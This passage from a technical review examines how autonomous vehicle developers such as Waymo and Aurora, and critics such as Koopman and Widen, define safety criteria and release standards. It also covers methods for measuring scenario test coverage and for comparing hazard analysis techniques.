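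However, all these people work for Waymo. Waymo (2025) has since announced that an outside testing firm, TÜV SÜD, audited its safety case programme. The auditors read policy documents, interviewed staff and found that the programme met an international standard on such arguments and an industry best practice. This is good evidence that Waymo follows a disciplined process, but the announcement describes no attempt to find hazards or dimensions that the process had missed.

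The 2023 paper says that well-made arguments "do not imply a good ADS", and that badly made ones do not imply a bad one.

### Twelve criteria for release

Two years later, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) listed twelve criteria that the company applies before it releases new software, moves into a new area or introduces a new vehicle.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
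|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Whether hazard analyses, and the requirements that follow from them, are complete |
| 2. Cybersecurity | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its test, and the risk from those that have not |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that others start |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | Expected collision rates by severity, against human drivers |
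| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving |
| 7. Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| 9. High-severity assessment | Scenarios that could cause serious injury |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, rated by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
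| 11. Risk management | Risks from missing or inadequate requirements |
| 12. Field safety | New risks that appear in service |

The high-severity assessment is the most relevant to completeness. Waymo checks how well it has covered the reasonably foreseeable scenarios with high injury potential and predicts how its software would perform in them. It also judges how well it is reducing the number of such scenarios it does not yet know about, for instance from how often it finds new ones.

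A falling discovery rate may mean that few dangerous scenarios remain, or that the company keeps searching in the same places. A fleet that drives only in dry weather will find fewer and fewer new scenarios, then find more when it first drives in a storm. Waymo also organizes the assessment by type of conflict, and a danger such as deep water may not fit any of the types. The paper describes the judgement about unknown scenarios as qualitative, and it gives a frequency threshold for setting priorities only as ">X%", without a number.

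Waymo's impeded progress criterion covers harm that a collision count would miss. Waymo compares the rates of improper stops, strandings (where someone has to retrieve the car) and slowings with targets. It looks separately at stops near high-speed routes, delays to other vehicles, cars that staff have to recover, and the contribution to collisions. The criterion addresses the kind of problem San Francisco's emergency responders reported, although the published wording doesn't distinguish a delayed fire engine from a delayed delivery van. The criterion also relies on rates, which can look acceptable until a city-wide blackout stops many cars at once.

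Risk management deals with gaps in the requirements. Waymo compares what the car was meant to do with what it does, or is likely to do, on the road or in simulation. Staff rate each risk this reveals by likelihood and severity. Any risk that stays above "very low" after mitigation becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline. The criterion requires someone to review and approve every escalated issue and the company to meet its deadlines, but as worded it does not require every issue to be closed before release.

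Field safety covers what Waymo missed before release. Staff monitor the fleet for new sources of risk and can suspend all or part of the service. Monitoring can reveal a missing dimension that nobody predicted if someone recognizes the event as dangerous and describes it well enough, but the public is exposed to the risk until then.

Waymo's twelve criteria are spread unevenly across its three classes of hazard. Only four apply to in-service operational hazards, the remainder class: system safety, verification and validation, risk management, and field safety. The paper gives the same four as its examples of process-based criteria, which concern whether people have done certain work properly. So the class where an unfamiliar hazard could easily end up has no criterion devoted to measured performance. Waymo does review operational and incident readiness in parallel with the twelve criteria.

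New criteria go through what the paper calls a "graduation process". A new method first informs the release decision without being a formal criterion, and may become one once staff from several departments agree. This prevents an untested measure from blocking a release or creating false confidence, but it also means that a newly discovered dimension can go some time without its own formal criterion. Waymo can still act during that time, because a single event can block or restrict a deployment, and the paper reports that both have happened.

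Favarò and colleagues write that the twelve criteria "may not be set in stone" and that new methods, a larger fleet or a new use could change them. They also say the criteria are "not intended to be sufficient" to show the absence of unreasonable risk, since they depend on supporting processes that the paper doesn't cover. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), which introduced the paper to the public, says that the industry has no consensus on how to show readiness.

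The owner of each method reports the results to a committee of senior leaders, who consider them together, without a formula, and make a recommendation to a safety board. Besides approving or rejecting a release, the board can narrow the ODD, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage, or allow fewer miles in a city where conditions are less certain. For example, rain may be within the ODD in two cities, but storms may be less predictable in one of them. A mileage cap helps even against hazards nobody has identified, because it limits how often the cars encounter them.

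### Aurora and the Open Autonomy framework

Aurora, which began a commercial driverless trucking service in Texas in 2025, divides its safety case differently. Aurora's top claim is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five claims support it:

- The vehicle is proficient, meaning safe in normal operation.
- It is fail-safe, meaning safe when something breaks.
- The company continuously improves by resolving the safety issues it identifies.
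- The vehicle is resilient to foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- The enterprise is trustworthy.

According to Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring*, these principles provide the breadth needed to support the top claim. They cover the company itself, unlike Waymo's five behavioural dimensions. Waymo handles organizational questions in its credibility assessment and safety management system.

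*Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) describes Aurora's framework as a "superset" of all the claims the company argues are necessary, from which staff select the relevant ones for each use. If the truck has no human operator, for example, they drop the claims about operator training and include claims about stopping safely after a fault. Aurora (2022) reported about 200 claims with an operator aboard, almost 500 without one, and about 550 when customers own and run the trucks.

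A superset is useful to reviewers because they can see which claims a team removed and ask why, but it doesn't help them find claims that nobody wrote. The claim about continuous improvement has the same limit, since it is a commitment to evaluate and resolve all "identified" safety issues that pose an unreasonable risk.

Aurora found one gap by comparing its needs with UL 4600. The standard deliberately leaves out road tests with human operators, so Aurora wrote its own claims about them. Comparing lists this way takes little effort and often reveals gaps, but it can't reveal a risk that every list omits.

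Aurora uses a version of the four areas in ISO 21448 to look for hazards beyond existing lists. In its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), Aurora promises "a comprehensive accounting" of the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, but admits that unknown hazardous scenarios are inherently difficult to think up. Its example is a developer who never considered that a truck might carry something as long as a windmill blade, so the automated vehicle failed to track such a truck properly. Aurora's own system has encountered such loads and can handle them, so this hazard is no longer unknown to Aurora. All published examples of unknown hazards have this weakness, because a hazard must be known before anyone can give it as an example.

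Aurora simulates dangerous scenarios that its trucks have never encountered, basing them on NHTSA's classification of police-reported crashes. This is a sensible source for rare collisions, but human drivers caused those crashes, so it is little help in identifying dangers that only driverless trucks create.

Wagner and Carlan's Open Autonomy framework is a template that any developer can adapt. It has three pillars: "Live It Right" covers the organization and its safety culture, "Engineer It Right" covers design and testing, and "Operate It Right" covers hazards that appear in service. The version they published in 2024 did not cover cybersecurity, but they planned to add it.

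Its most useful feature for completeness is the safety performance indicator, a measurement attached to a claim to detect when the claim might be false. Engineers draw a fault tree, which shows how combinations of causes lead to a hazard, and estimate how often each cause occurs. They then compare the estimates with what happens on the road. Suppose the tree predicts two near misses with pedestrians per 100,000 miles and the fleet has five. Either an estimate is wrong or the tree lacks a cause. Engineers can check by measuring the rate of each known cause. If these rates still add up to two, a missing cause is the more likely explanation.

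An indicator can reveal a gap without showing what is missing, and it must measure the right outcome to reveal the gap at all. For example, an indicator for near misses with pedestrians would not detect a car that stalls in water.

Wagner and Carlan show that Aurora's five claims fit under their three pillars. Proficiency, fail-safety and resilience go under engineering, continuous improvement under operation, and trustworthiness under the organization. Waymo's three layers fit too. But the frameworks are not independent. Wagner and Carlan's company, Edge Case Research, helped to write UL 4600 and reviewed the safety case framework of Uber's self-driving unit, and Aurora adopted that framework after buying the unit. People who share standards and experience may overlook the same risks, so the agreement between the frameworks does not show that nothing large is missing.

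### Koopman and Widen's six criteria

The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen start from what the public and the law will accept. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they object to treating "safer than a human driver" as the main test. They propose six criteria and argue that a vehicle must meet all of them.

The first is positive risk balance, meaning no more harm than human drivers cause in comparable conditions. They regard this as necessary but hard to measure. In Pennsylvania, for example, the death rate per mile differs by a factor of about five between the safest and most dangerous types of road, so a comparison that ignores road type can mislead. A new robotaxi's advantage may also come from automatic emergency braking that older cars lack. Its computer driver could then be worse than a human driving the same vehicle,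 even if the overall comparison favored the robotaxi.

Deaths are also too rare to measure reliably over a few million miles. Koopman and Widen cite a US rate of about one death per 74 million miles, and when they wrote, robotaxi companies claimed one to three million miles each. Larger fleets have since eased that problem, but choosing a fair comparison is still difficult.

Their second criterion forbids shifting risk to vulnerable people. They quote an example from another researcher in which automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. If $h_i$ is the harm to group $i$ with automated vehicles and $b_i$ the harm with human drivers, a test of net risk requires only

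$$\sum_i (h_i - b_i) < 0.$$

The example passes, because 900 fewer people die. It fails if the developer must also show $h_i \le b_i$ for pedestrians.

The third dimension is negligent driving. A court would not excuse a driver who ran a red light and killed someone just because the driver had saved lives elsewhere, and Koopman and Widen want computer drivers held to the same standard. They also want strong defensive driving, so developers should count crashes that were legally another driver's fault. For example, a fleet that brakes without warning might be hit from behind twice as often as human drivers without ever being legally at fault.

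The remaining criteria are conformance to industry safety standards, absence of unreasonable risk from each particular behaviour, and attention to ethics and equity. The second reflects how regulators work. NHTSA usually orders or negotiates a recall over a specific defect, such as Tesla's software rolling through stop signs, regardless of the vehicle's overall crash rate. The third includes who bears the risks of testing, how openly companies report crashes, and whether a company blames a human operator for its own failures.

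Comparing the six with Waymo's release criteria shows where the two sets differ.

| Koopman and Widen | Nearest of Waymo's twelve |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Predicted collision risk |
| No risk transfer | Vulnerable road users, in part |
| Little negligence, good defensive driving | Rules of the road, collision avoidance testing |
| Conformance to standards | None directly |
| No unreasonable risk from any behaviour | Risk management, conservative severity estimates |
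| Ethics and equity | None |

The match on risk transfer is partial because Waymo's criterion covers people outside cars but doesn't single out children, disabled people or road workers.

There is a good case against making every criterion a strict requirement. If a vehicle would save many lives but fails one test, delaying it also leads to deaths. Koopman and Widen accept that their rule on risk transfer may limit the technology's benefits. The rule is also hard to apply to small groups, because with enough groups, at least one will have an unusually high number of victims in a given year by chance. A workable version therefore needs a margin for statistical noise. Their third criterion, "vanishingly small" negligence, also needs a numerical threshold.

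The critics' argument is strongest when a problem is specific and affordable to fix. If a developer knows its cars roll through stop signs, its overall crash rate is little excuse for leaving the problem unfixed.

Neither the critics' list nor Waymo's has been shown to be complete. The critics' list also grew out of incidents, and Koopman (2024) added a seventh heading, on trust, in a talk later that year. The Center for Auto Safety, also outside the industry, describes its *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) as a supplement to a full safety evaluation.

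Waymo replied directly in a 2025 paper, which cites Koopman and Widen when it calls the debate between aggregate measures and the judgement of single events a "false choice". Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo has long used both and that safety requires both. The twelve criteria support this, since they include both predicted collision rates, which are an aggregate measure, and the review of individual bugs.

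This answers the charge that a developer looks only at net risk. But Koopman and Widen also want both kinds of measure, and the reply doesn't address their main demand, that a vehicle meet every criterion. Waymo combines its twelve results by judgement, gives none of them formal priority, and says that a single failing indicator rarely amounts to unreasonable risk. Strong results on some criteria could therefore outweigh a weak result on another, unless the safety board decides otherwise.

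### What outsiders can check

Waymo's 2025 paper includes no results. It also leaves out targets and quantitative benchmarks, on the grounds that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Two developers could therefore publish the same criterion on impeded progress even if one tolerated a stranding every 10,000 miles and the other tolerated one every million miles.

Publishing the criteria is still useful because it lets anyone see that Waymo has one for cars that block traffic but none for equity, and argue about it. But the published criteria are too general to show, after a crash or a stranding, whether engineers missed a scenario parameter, left a combination of parameters untested, or shipped a fix that failed.

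Koopman has asked companies to state their release criteria in advance and track the results. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, but privately, so outsiders can't check whether it later relaxed them.

Other developers disclose different parts of their frameworks. Aurora has published the top four levels of its framework, while Wagner and Carlan published nine levels of theirs but withheld the evidence templates. The most important material is at the lower levels. *Guiding the Industry* (Beuse, 2025) describes a new best practice for the "lowest-level claims", the detailed, testable statements that evidence must support directly. A reader could check those claims to see whether they cover water depth.

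Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US* reports that Aurora shared its completed safety case with NHTSA, the federal trucking regulator and several Texas agencies before it removed the human operators. But Aurora opposes making safety cases compulsory. Beuse and Lieu argue that a mandate would turn honest self-examination into box-ticking, but they believe every company building the technology should openly share its safety case.

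## Tests of how much of a known scenario space has been covered

Once a developer has chosen a list of scenario parameters, it can measure how much of the resulting scenario space it has tested. The usual procedure has six steps.

1. Engineers choose the parameters, such as the speeds of the car and of a crossing pedestrian.
2. They set a range or a list of values for each one.
3. They generate concrete scenarios by picking one value for every parameter.
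4. They run the scenarios, mostly in simulation, and score the results.
5. They measure what share of the space the tests have covered.
6. They add tests where failures cluster, correct the software and run the tests again.

Step 1 sets the list, and the other five steps take it as given. If failures cluster at certain speeds, engineers can divide the speed range more finely. They will return to step 1 only if someone suspects that the failures depend on something not on the list.

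### The volume of a scenario space

Stefani and colleagues measured coverage for their aircraft system by counting bins. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, use volume instead. If a space has $N$ continuous parameters, each running from $a_i$ to $b_i$, and $M$ discrete parameters, each with $|Q_j|$ possible values, its volume is

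$$V = \prod_{i=1}^{N} (b_i - a_i) \cdot \prod_{j=1}^{M} |Q_j|$$

and coverage is the volume that the developer has verified as safe, divided by the total:

$$c = \frac{V_{\text{verified}}}{V}$$

In the earlier example, a car drives at 20 to 60 km/h and a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. Adding two discrete parameters, light (day or night) and road surface (dry, wet or icy), makes the volume 40 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 960.

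A single test is a point with no volume, so Zhao and colleagues draw a box around it that extends a distance $w_i$ to either side of each tested value. The box has volume $V_0 = \prod 2w_i$, and full coverage takes at least $n = \lceil V/V_0 \rceil$ evenly spaced tests. If engineers accept that one test can represent car speeds within 2.5 km/h and walking speeds within 0.5 km/h of those tested, then $V_0$ = 5 × 1 = 5 and they need 192 tests. Once 48 of these tests have passed, coverage is 25%.

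The coverage figure depends heavily on the size of the box assigned to each test. If the engineers halve both distances, they need 768 tests to cover the space, and the same 48 passes cover only 6.25% of it. Zhao and colleagues admit that it is optimistic to assume the field will agree on how much volume to credit to a single test.

Volume is still a better guide than mileage. A fleet that drives the same quiet highways every day adds miles quickly, but most of them fall in boxes it has already filled. But like the size of an area in ISO 21448, volume doesn't measure how often scenarios occur. Icy roads make up a third of the space in the example, whether the city freezes every night or once in ten years. The developer could reach 67% coverage without testing on a dry road.

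Coverage computed with the formula also can't reveal a missing parameter, because a discrete parameter with only one value multiplies the volume by one. The result is the same whether engineers deliberately fixed the water depth at zero or never thought about water.

### Ten parameters and an eleventh

Ten parameters with five values each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one minute per test, a single computer would need more than 18 years to run them all. A thousand computers would need about a week, but they would have to start again for every new software version.

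Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering every small group of values instead of every full combination. The ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair of parameters has 25 pairs of values, which makes 1,125 value pairs. One test contains 45 of them, so covering every pair takes at least 1,125 / 45 = 25 tests. By the same reasoning, covering every triple takes at least 125 tests. Practical suites are larger because tests inevitably repeat some pairs. With five values per parameter, 25 tests can cover every pair for at most six parameters.

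Combinatorial testing uses fewer tests by assuming that most failures need only two or three particular parameter values at once. A suite of 40 tests that covers every pair of values may easily miss a failure that occurs only at night, in fog, when a cyclist crosses from the left. If each of those three parameters has five possible values, there are 125 combinations, and 40 tests can include at most 40 of them.

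If the engineers had held fixed an eleventh parameter, also with five values, the full space would have 48,828,125 combinations. Testing every combination of the first ten parameters would then cover 20% of the full space. If the engineers had overlooked two such parameters, the same tests would cover 4%.

The drop is much smaller if the developer counts only pairs or triples.

| What the developer counts | Coverage with ten parameters | Coverage after adding the eleventh |
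|---|---|---|
| Full combinations | 100% | 20% |
| Triples of values | 100% | 78% |
| Pairs of values | 100% | 85% |
| Single values | 100% | 93% |

For example, the old tests cover all 1,125 old pairs and 50 of the 250 new ones. A developer that reports pairwise coverage could therefore discover a serious gap in its list of dimensions and see the figure fall by only about 15 percentage points, even though the car might fail at all four untested values.

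### Four ways to choose the tests

Developers and researchers use several methods to select tests from a space that is too large to exhaust.

| Method | How it selects the next test | Main weakness within the listed space |
|---|---|---|
| Grid sampling | Works through all combinations at regular steps | The number of tests multiplies with every parameter |
| Combinatorial suite | Fits every pair or triple of values into few tests | Can miss failures that need more values at once |
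| Situation coverage | Favours values that earlier tests used least | Leaves most full combinations untested |
| Failure-seeking search | Varies the most dangerous scenarios found so far | Finds many copies of one failure and neglects other regions |

Grid sampling, combinatorial suites and situation coverage are designed to spread tests across the space, so a coverage figure is a suitable measure for them. Failure-seeking search is designed to find crashes, so a developer could use it for months and learn little about the parts of the space it skipped. All four methods set values for parameters already on the list without adding new ones.

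### Situation coverage at a simulated junction

*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) compared situation coverage with random selection. The simulated car met one other car at a T-junction. The two cars' starting points and destinations gave 12 situations in which their paths crossed. Eight other parameters described the weather and road, including fog, rain, friction and standing water. Each had six bins, so the space had 12 × 6⁸, or about 20 million, combinations.

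Their program counted how often it had used each value and made the less-used ones more likely to come up next, without forcing every value to appear equally often.

The test car detected other vehicles with one camera and a neural network, and braked if a vehicle seemed close enough and near enough to the centre of the image. Tahir and Alexander then introduced three faults, one at a time. The first made the car ignore any vehicle detected with less than 95% confidence. The second made it ignore vehicles that were not in the exact centre of the image, and the third made it react only when a vehicle was extremely close. They ran 100 tests with each method for each version of the car and counted collisions.

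| Selection method | No planted fault | Fault 1 | Fault 2 | Fault 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 | 69 | 54 | 40 |
| Situation coverage | 30 | 58 | 51 | 37 |

The simple car crashed 30 times without a planted fault, sometimes because the other car turned into it with no warning. After subtracting those 30, Tahir and Alexander attribute 39, 24 and 10 collisions to the faults under random selection, and 28, 21 and 7 under situation coverage. Random selection produced slightly more each time, but with only 100 runs per set, the differences could be due to chance. They conclude that the two methods are about equally good at triggering faults.

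The researchers prefer situation coverage because it revealed more about the car's weaknesses. Random selection tried some of the 12 junction situations so rarely that their failure rate was 100%. Spreading the runs evenly across situations made the rates more trustworthy, although about eight runs per situation is still very few. It also let the researchers compare road conditions. Collisions became more common as the amount of water on the road increased, because the water added noise to the camera image, but not as friction fell.

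The experiment also shows how much a coverage figure depends on what engineers count. A set of 100 runs could easily include all 60 single values on the list, but would cover less than 0.001% of the full combinations of those values.

The list had an entry for water on the road, but the researchers counted only collisions with the other car as failures, so a car that stalled in a flood would have passed. They also left out pedestrians, cyclists, other junction shapes and collisions during merging, and recommended that later researchers add them by hand. An earlier explanation of the project, the University of York's *Situation hyperspace* (2020), calls designing the space "one of the most challenging tasks". The team consulted existing descriptions of the driving environment, including one from NHTSA, to design it.

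### Searching for crashes

A failure-seeking search needs a measure of danger, such as the time until two vehicles would collide. A genetic algorithm runs a batch of scenarios, keeps the most dangerous ones, mixes their parameter values to make new scenarios, and repeats. Other searches use reinforcement learning to train the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations.

Testing tools often find many crashes that reveal little about the car. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) collected several examples in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. Reviewers manually checked 192 crashes found by a tool called AV-Fuzzer and blamed the other vehicles for 151 of them. Another tool, DoppelTest, generated 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in a crash. Only four of those were distinct, and the rest differed from them only in objects that should not have affected the car's driving.

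Li and colleagues argue that a fair test must force the car to react and leave it a safe way out. If the car would cross a junction safely without changing speed, the test can't distinguish careful driving from luck. If another vehicle swerves into it at the last moment, even a perfect driver would crash. The most informative tests are near the limit of what the car can do.

They calculate this boundary for simple conflicts. The test car has to give way at a merge or crossing, another car approaches at the speed limit $v_l$, and a third car stands still on the test car's route beyond the conflict point. Let $T$ be the time the test car needs to reach the conflict point if it accelerates, and $B$ the distance it then needs to stop. Going first is safe only if

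$$x_a \ge T \cdot v_l \quad \text{and} \quad x_f \ge B,$$

where $x_a$ is the approaching car's distance from the conflict point and $x_f$ is the stationary car's distance beyond it. The hardest fair test sets both distances to their minimum. In one case, for a car moving at 5 m/s and 11 metres from the conflict point, the minimums were 27.6 and 12.6 metres.

Li and colleagues used this method to test eight publicly available autopilots, four built mainly from separate modules and four using end-to-end AI. At crossings with yield signs, seven misjudged the boundary and drove unsafely in 47% to 72% of the tests. The eighth failed there in other ways. The researchers concentrated their tests where the decision was difficult, so these percentages are not crash rates for ordinary traffic.

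### When a passed test says little about its neighbours

Counting the box around a test as covered makes sense only if the car would also pass elsewhere in the box, and the same experiments weaken that assumption. Engineers often go further and assume that a car that passes a hard test will pass easier versions.

Five of the eight autopilots broke that rule by passing a test and then failing when the researchers gave them more room. All four end-to-end systems did this, in 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests for the affected scenario types.

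The autopilots were also inconsistent in situations they had already handled. The one supplied with the CARLA simulator passed the 11-metre test described above. The researchers then started a new test from a moment partway through that run, with the same positions and speeds, and the car accelerated more gently and collided. All eight autopilots behaved inconsistently when accelerating, and seven did when braking. The Apollo autopilot needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 m/s when it began braking at that speed than when it had begun braking at 30 m/s.

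Smaller boxes only partly solve the problem for such a system, because the outcome also depends on how the car reached the tested state. Li and colleagues conclude that coverage won't mean much unless developers design autopilots to behave consistently. But their results come from open systems and don't show how a commercial system such as Waymo's behaves.

One of their techniques, which can help find missing parameters, is to change something that should make no difference and check whether the car behaves differently. An autopilot called LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 metres away, but when the researchers added a second car behind it, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass. Other autopilots passed a test but failed it after the researchers rotated the whole scene on the map. An engineer still has to think of the factor to change but doesn't need to know beforehand that it matters,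 so the technique could expose a parameter that a developer had considered and wrongly dismissed.

### What Waymo's collision avoidance tests can reach

Waymo's collision avoidance testing is a much larger example of scenario testing. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the version Waymo used before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. It had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% involving pedestrians or cyclists and 52% involving vehicles. Waymo sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict. In every group, its software met the requirement to match or beat the model of an attentive driver on both collisions and serious injuries.

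To keep tests fair, Li and colleagues would leave out scenarios in which another vehicle runs a red light, because the car under test is entitled to expect others to obey the rules. Waymo includes these scenarios and compares the outcome with what the model driver could have achieved. This seems the better choice for a robotaxi, which will meet people who run red lights, but the result then depends on how good the model is.

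Waymo's engineers test representative cases rather than every combination. Kusano and colleagues estimate that testing all possible appearances of objects alone could make the programme hundreds to thousands of times larger. When a car pulls out of a driveway into the Waymo vehicle's lane, for example, the engineers vary the parked vehicles that block the view but not the number of lanes further away, which they expect to make no difference. Each such judgement removes a parameter from the test space, and LMDrive's reaction to the second car shows how one could be wrong.

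The scenarios come from several sources, which differ in what they can contribute.

| Source | What it can contribute |
|---|---|
| A structured language for describing scenarios | New combinations of listed road users, positions, road features and manoeuvres |
| Human crash records and recordings of ordinary driving | Conflicts that people have had, including unlisted factors if the record mentions them |
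| Waymo's own driving data | Conditions its vehicles have met, including ones nobody predicted |
| Staff analysis of a new operating area | Factors that experts recognize as different |

The move from the Phoenix suburbs to San Francisco illustrates the last two. In Waymo's data, groups of more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times more likely in San Francisco, and scooter and skateboard riders passing close and fast were 17 times more common in the new areas. Engineers added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, and someone jumps from the back of a double-parked truck. They also repeated the entire evaluation in simulated light fog, because the new ODD included it.

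Waymo then checked the database against road-test events in which a human test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided. Of 419 such events in which another road user had started the conflict, 106 (25%) had no equivalent in the database. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle had left a parking spot or driveway in a way that the scenarios didn't include.

Kusano and colleagues see this as confirmation that the database already covered most conflicts, and as a reason to keep comparing it with road tests. It is also a warning, because a careful search of combinations, crash records and experience from an earlier city still missed a quarter of these events. Most of the gaps may have been new values or combinations of existing parameters, as an unusual exit from a driveway probably is, but they don't say whether any required a new parameter.

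Road data is the most promising source of new parameters, but Waymo filters it for this purpose. The tests cover only conflicts that other road users start, so a recording of a car driving alone into deep water would not enter the comparison. The tests also exclude any further collision that might follow an evasive manoeuvre. To find what this programme leaves out, Waymo uses methods including hazard analysis and replaying past drives with new software.

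### Scenarios from generative models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language and video models to generate scenarios. These models were trained on descriptions or images of far more events than any test fleet has encountered, so their scenarios might include a danger that engineers overlooked.

Much of this work still starts from a fixed structure. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines 21 driving behaviours with layers of operating conditions to generate families of scenarios. It also proposes labelling a fleet's recordings by behaviour and conditions to see which combinations the fleet has experienced. This can reveal missing combinations, but only of behaviours and conditions already on the list. A recording that fits none of the labels could be valuable evidence of a gap in the list itself.

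Crash reports can bring in outside information. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses a language model to turn a written report into a formal scenario, then produces thousands of variations in the surroundings, the timing and the behaviour of those involved. If the report mentions a fallen power line and the formal language can express it, engineers can test this new parameter from the crash, with the variations supplying new values around it.

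A language model has more freedom when it writes scenarios as ordinary text. *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write ten new versions of each of five layers for each of ten driving scenes, or 500 descriptions per experiment. Diversity was measured by how similar the descriptions were in meaning. For the first layer, the generated sets had similarity scores between 0.81 and 0.88, compared with 0.92 for the original scenes, so the generated sets were more varied.

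With such a method, the model could write "the underpass is half a metre deep in water" even if the developer's list has no entry for depth. This is the only approach in this section that could plausibly propose a new parameter before anyone has observed or named it. But a diversity score doesn't show that a scenario is realistic or dangerous. For example, adding a purple bus might raise the score without teaching engineers anything. A second model can be used to evaluate the scenarios, but *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that this kind of evaluation still depends on handcrafted prompts.

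Video models also generate what the car's sensors would detect. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) presented the Waymo World Model, whose example scenes include a tornado, a fire and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, it builds on a general model trained on a large video collection and generates camera images and lidar data. Engineers can therefore simulate things the fleet has never encountered, such as an elephant on the road.

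This means a developer can test its software on a flood without first recording one. But someone must already have thought of flooding to request a flooded street. The model might add a detail that nobody requested, like the furniture, and an engineer who notices it might realize that floating objects need their own tests.

### What a coverage figure proves

Full coverage of a listed space means that the car has passed at least one test in every box. It rules out some serious oversights, such as never having tested a listed road type at night. To conclude that the car is safe throughout its ODD, a developer also has to show that the list contains every parameter that matters, that a car that passes one test in a box would pass any other test in that box, and that the simulator is accurate.

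Mathematical proof can remove the second of these conditions. In reachability analysis, engineers calculate every state that a car and the vehicles around it could reach within a given time. If none of those states is a collision, the result holds for the whole region, including the points between tests. Zhao and colleagues note that such proofs can in principle reach 100% coverage, but only of the simulated world. The proof assumes that the equations describe the real car and its surroundings, so it doesn't cover floods if the equations leave out water depth.

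Simulator accuracy is hard to establish for the same scenarios that make simulation necessary. Before each new driverless launch, Waymo repeated about 70 of its collision avoidance scenarios on a test track with the same software. It required the simulator to predict at least as many collisions as happened on the track, and in most runs to place the simulated car level with or ahead of the real one. This is a sensible check against optimistic results, but Waymo could do it only with soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, because using a second real car risked a collision. The comparison therefore excluded conflicts with other vehicles, which made up about half of the scenarios.

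In *Efficient Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems through Virtual Testing*, a doctoral thesis funded by BMW, Sebastian Wagner simulates real test drives, compares each simulation with the original drive, and then varies the scenario. The comparison gives evidence that the simulator is accurate near conditions a real car has driven in. It gives much less evidence of its accuracy in a tornado or on a flooded street, where there may be no real drive to compare. A generated flood can also produce realistic camera and lidar data without reproducing how water lifts a car or stops its motor.

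A difference between simulated and real test results may be a sign of a missing parameter. If a real car skids where the simulated one did not, with every listed value the same, the cause may be random variation, a modelling error, or a factor nobody had listed, such as a film of oil. This comparison can reveal a missing parameter only if the unlisted factor is present during the real test. For example, if a simulator leaves out standing water, its results will still match those of a real car on a dry track.

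## Estimates of how much a list leaves out

Coverage tests measure how thoroughly a developer has explored the risk dimensions on its list. To estimate what the list leaves out, the developer needs a second list of hazards, such as one from another team's analysis or from road records. The differences between the two lists give some idea of how many hazards are missing from both.

### Different methods on the same system

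Engineers have several methods for finding hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they ask how each component could fail and what would happen next. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of about five or six people looks for ways the system could deviate from its design. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), engineers draw the system as a set of control loops. For each command, they ask what would happen if it never came, was wrong, came at the wrong time or stopped too soon. Engineers can use STPA to find hazards that arise when every component works as designed, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls it important for complex systems.

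In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied both methods to a forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver about an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't react. One researcher did the STPA analysis first. Another then did the FMEA from the same documents without looking at the STPA results.

FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. By the researchers' count, 13 were common to both, which makes 30 different hazards, so each method missed more than a quarter of the combined list. For example, FMEA missed that a false signal could make the car brake for no reason, and STPA missed that an attacker could pose as one of the car's sensors.

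One person applied each method, so the differences may be due as much to the people as to the methods. Neither analysis found a hazard caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system may involve too little human input for such hazards. But the system depends on a driver who responds to warnings, and a driver might stop watching the road because the car has always braked in time.

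In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) asked 21 students in three groups to look for safety requirements in the software of a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each group used a different method (STPA, FMEA or fault tree analysis) on each system.

| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
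|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The shares of requirements add up to 100%, so they are fractions of a pooled count and don't measure how much the methods' findings overlap. The types, such as missing inputs and wrong outputs, are more informative. Even STPA missed 30% of the types that the three methods found together. The students had little experience of safety analysis, so professionals might do better.

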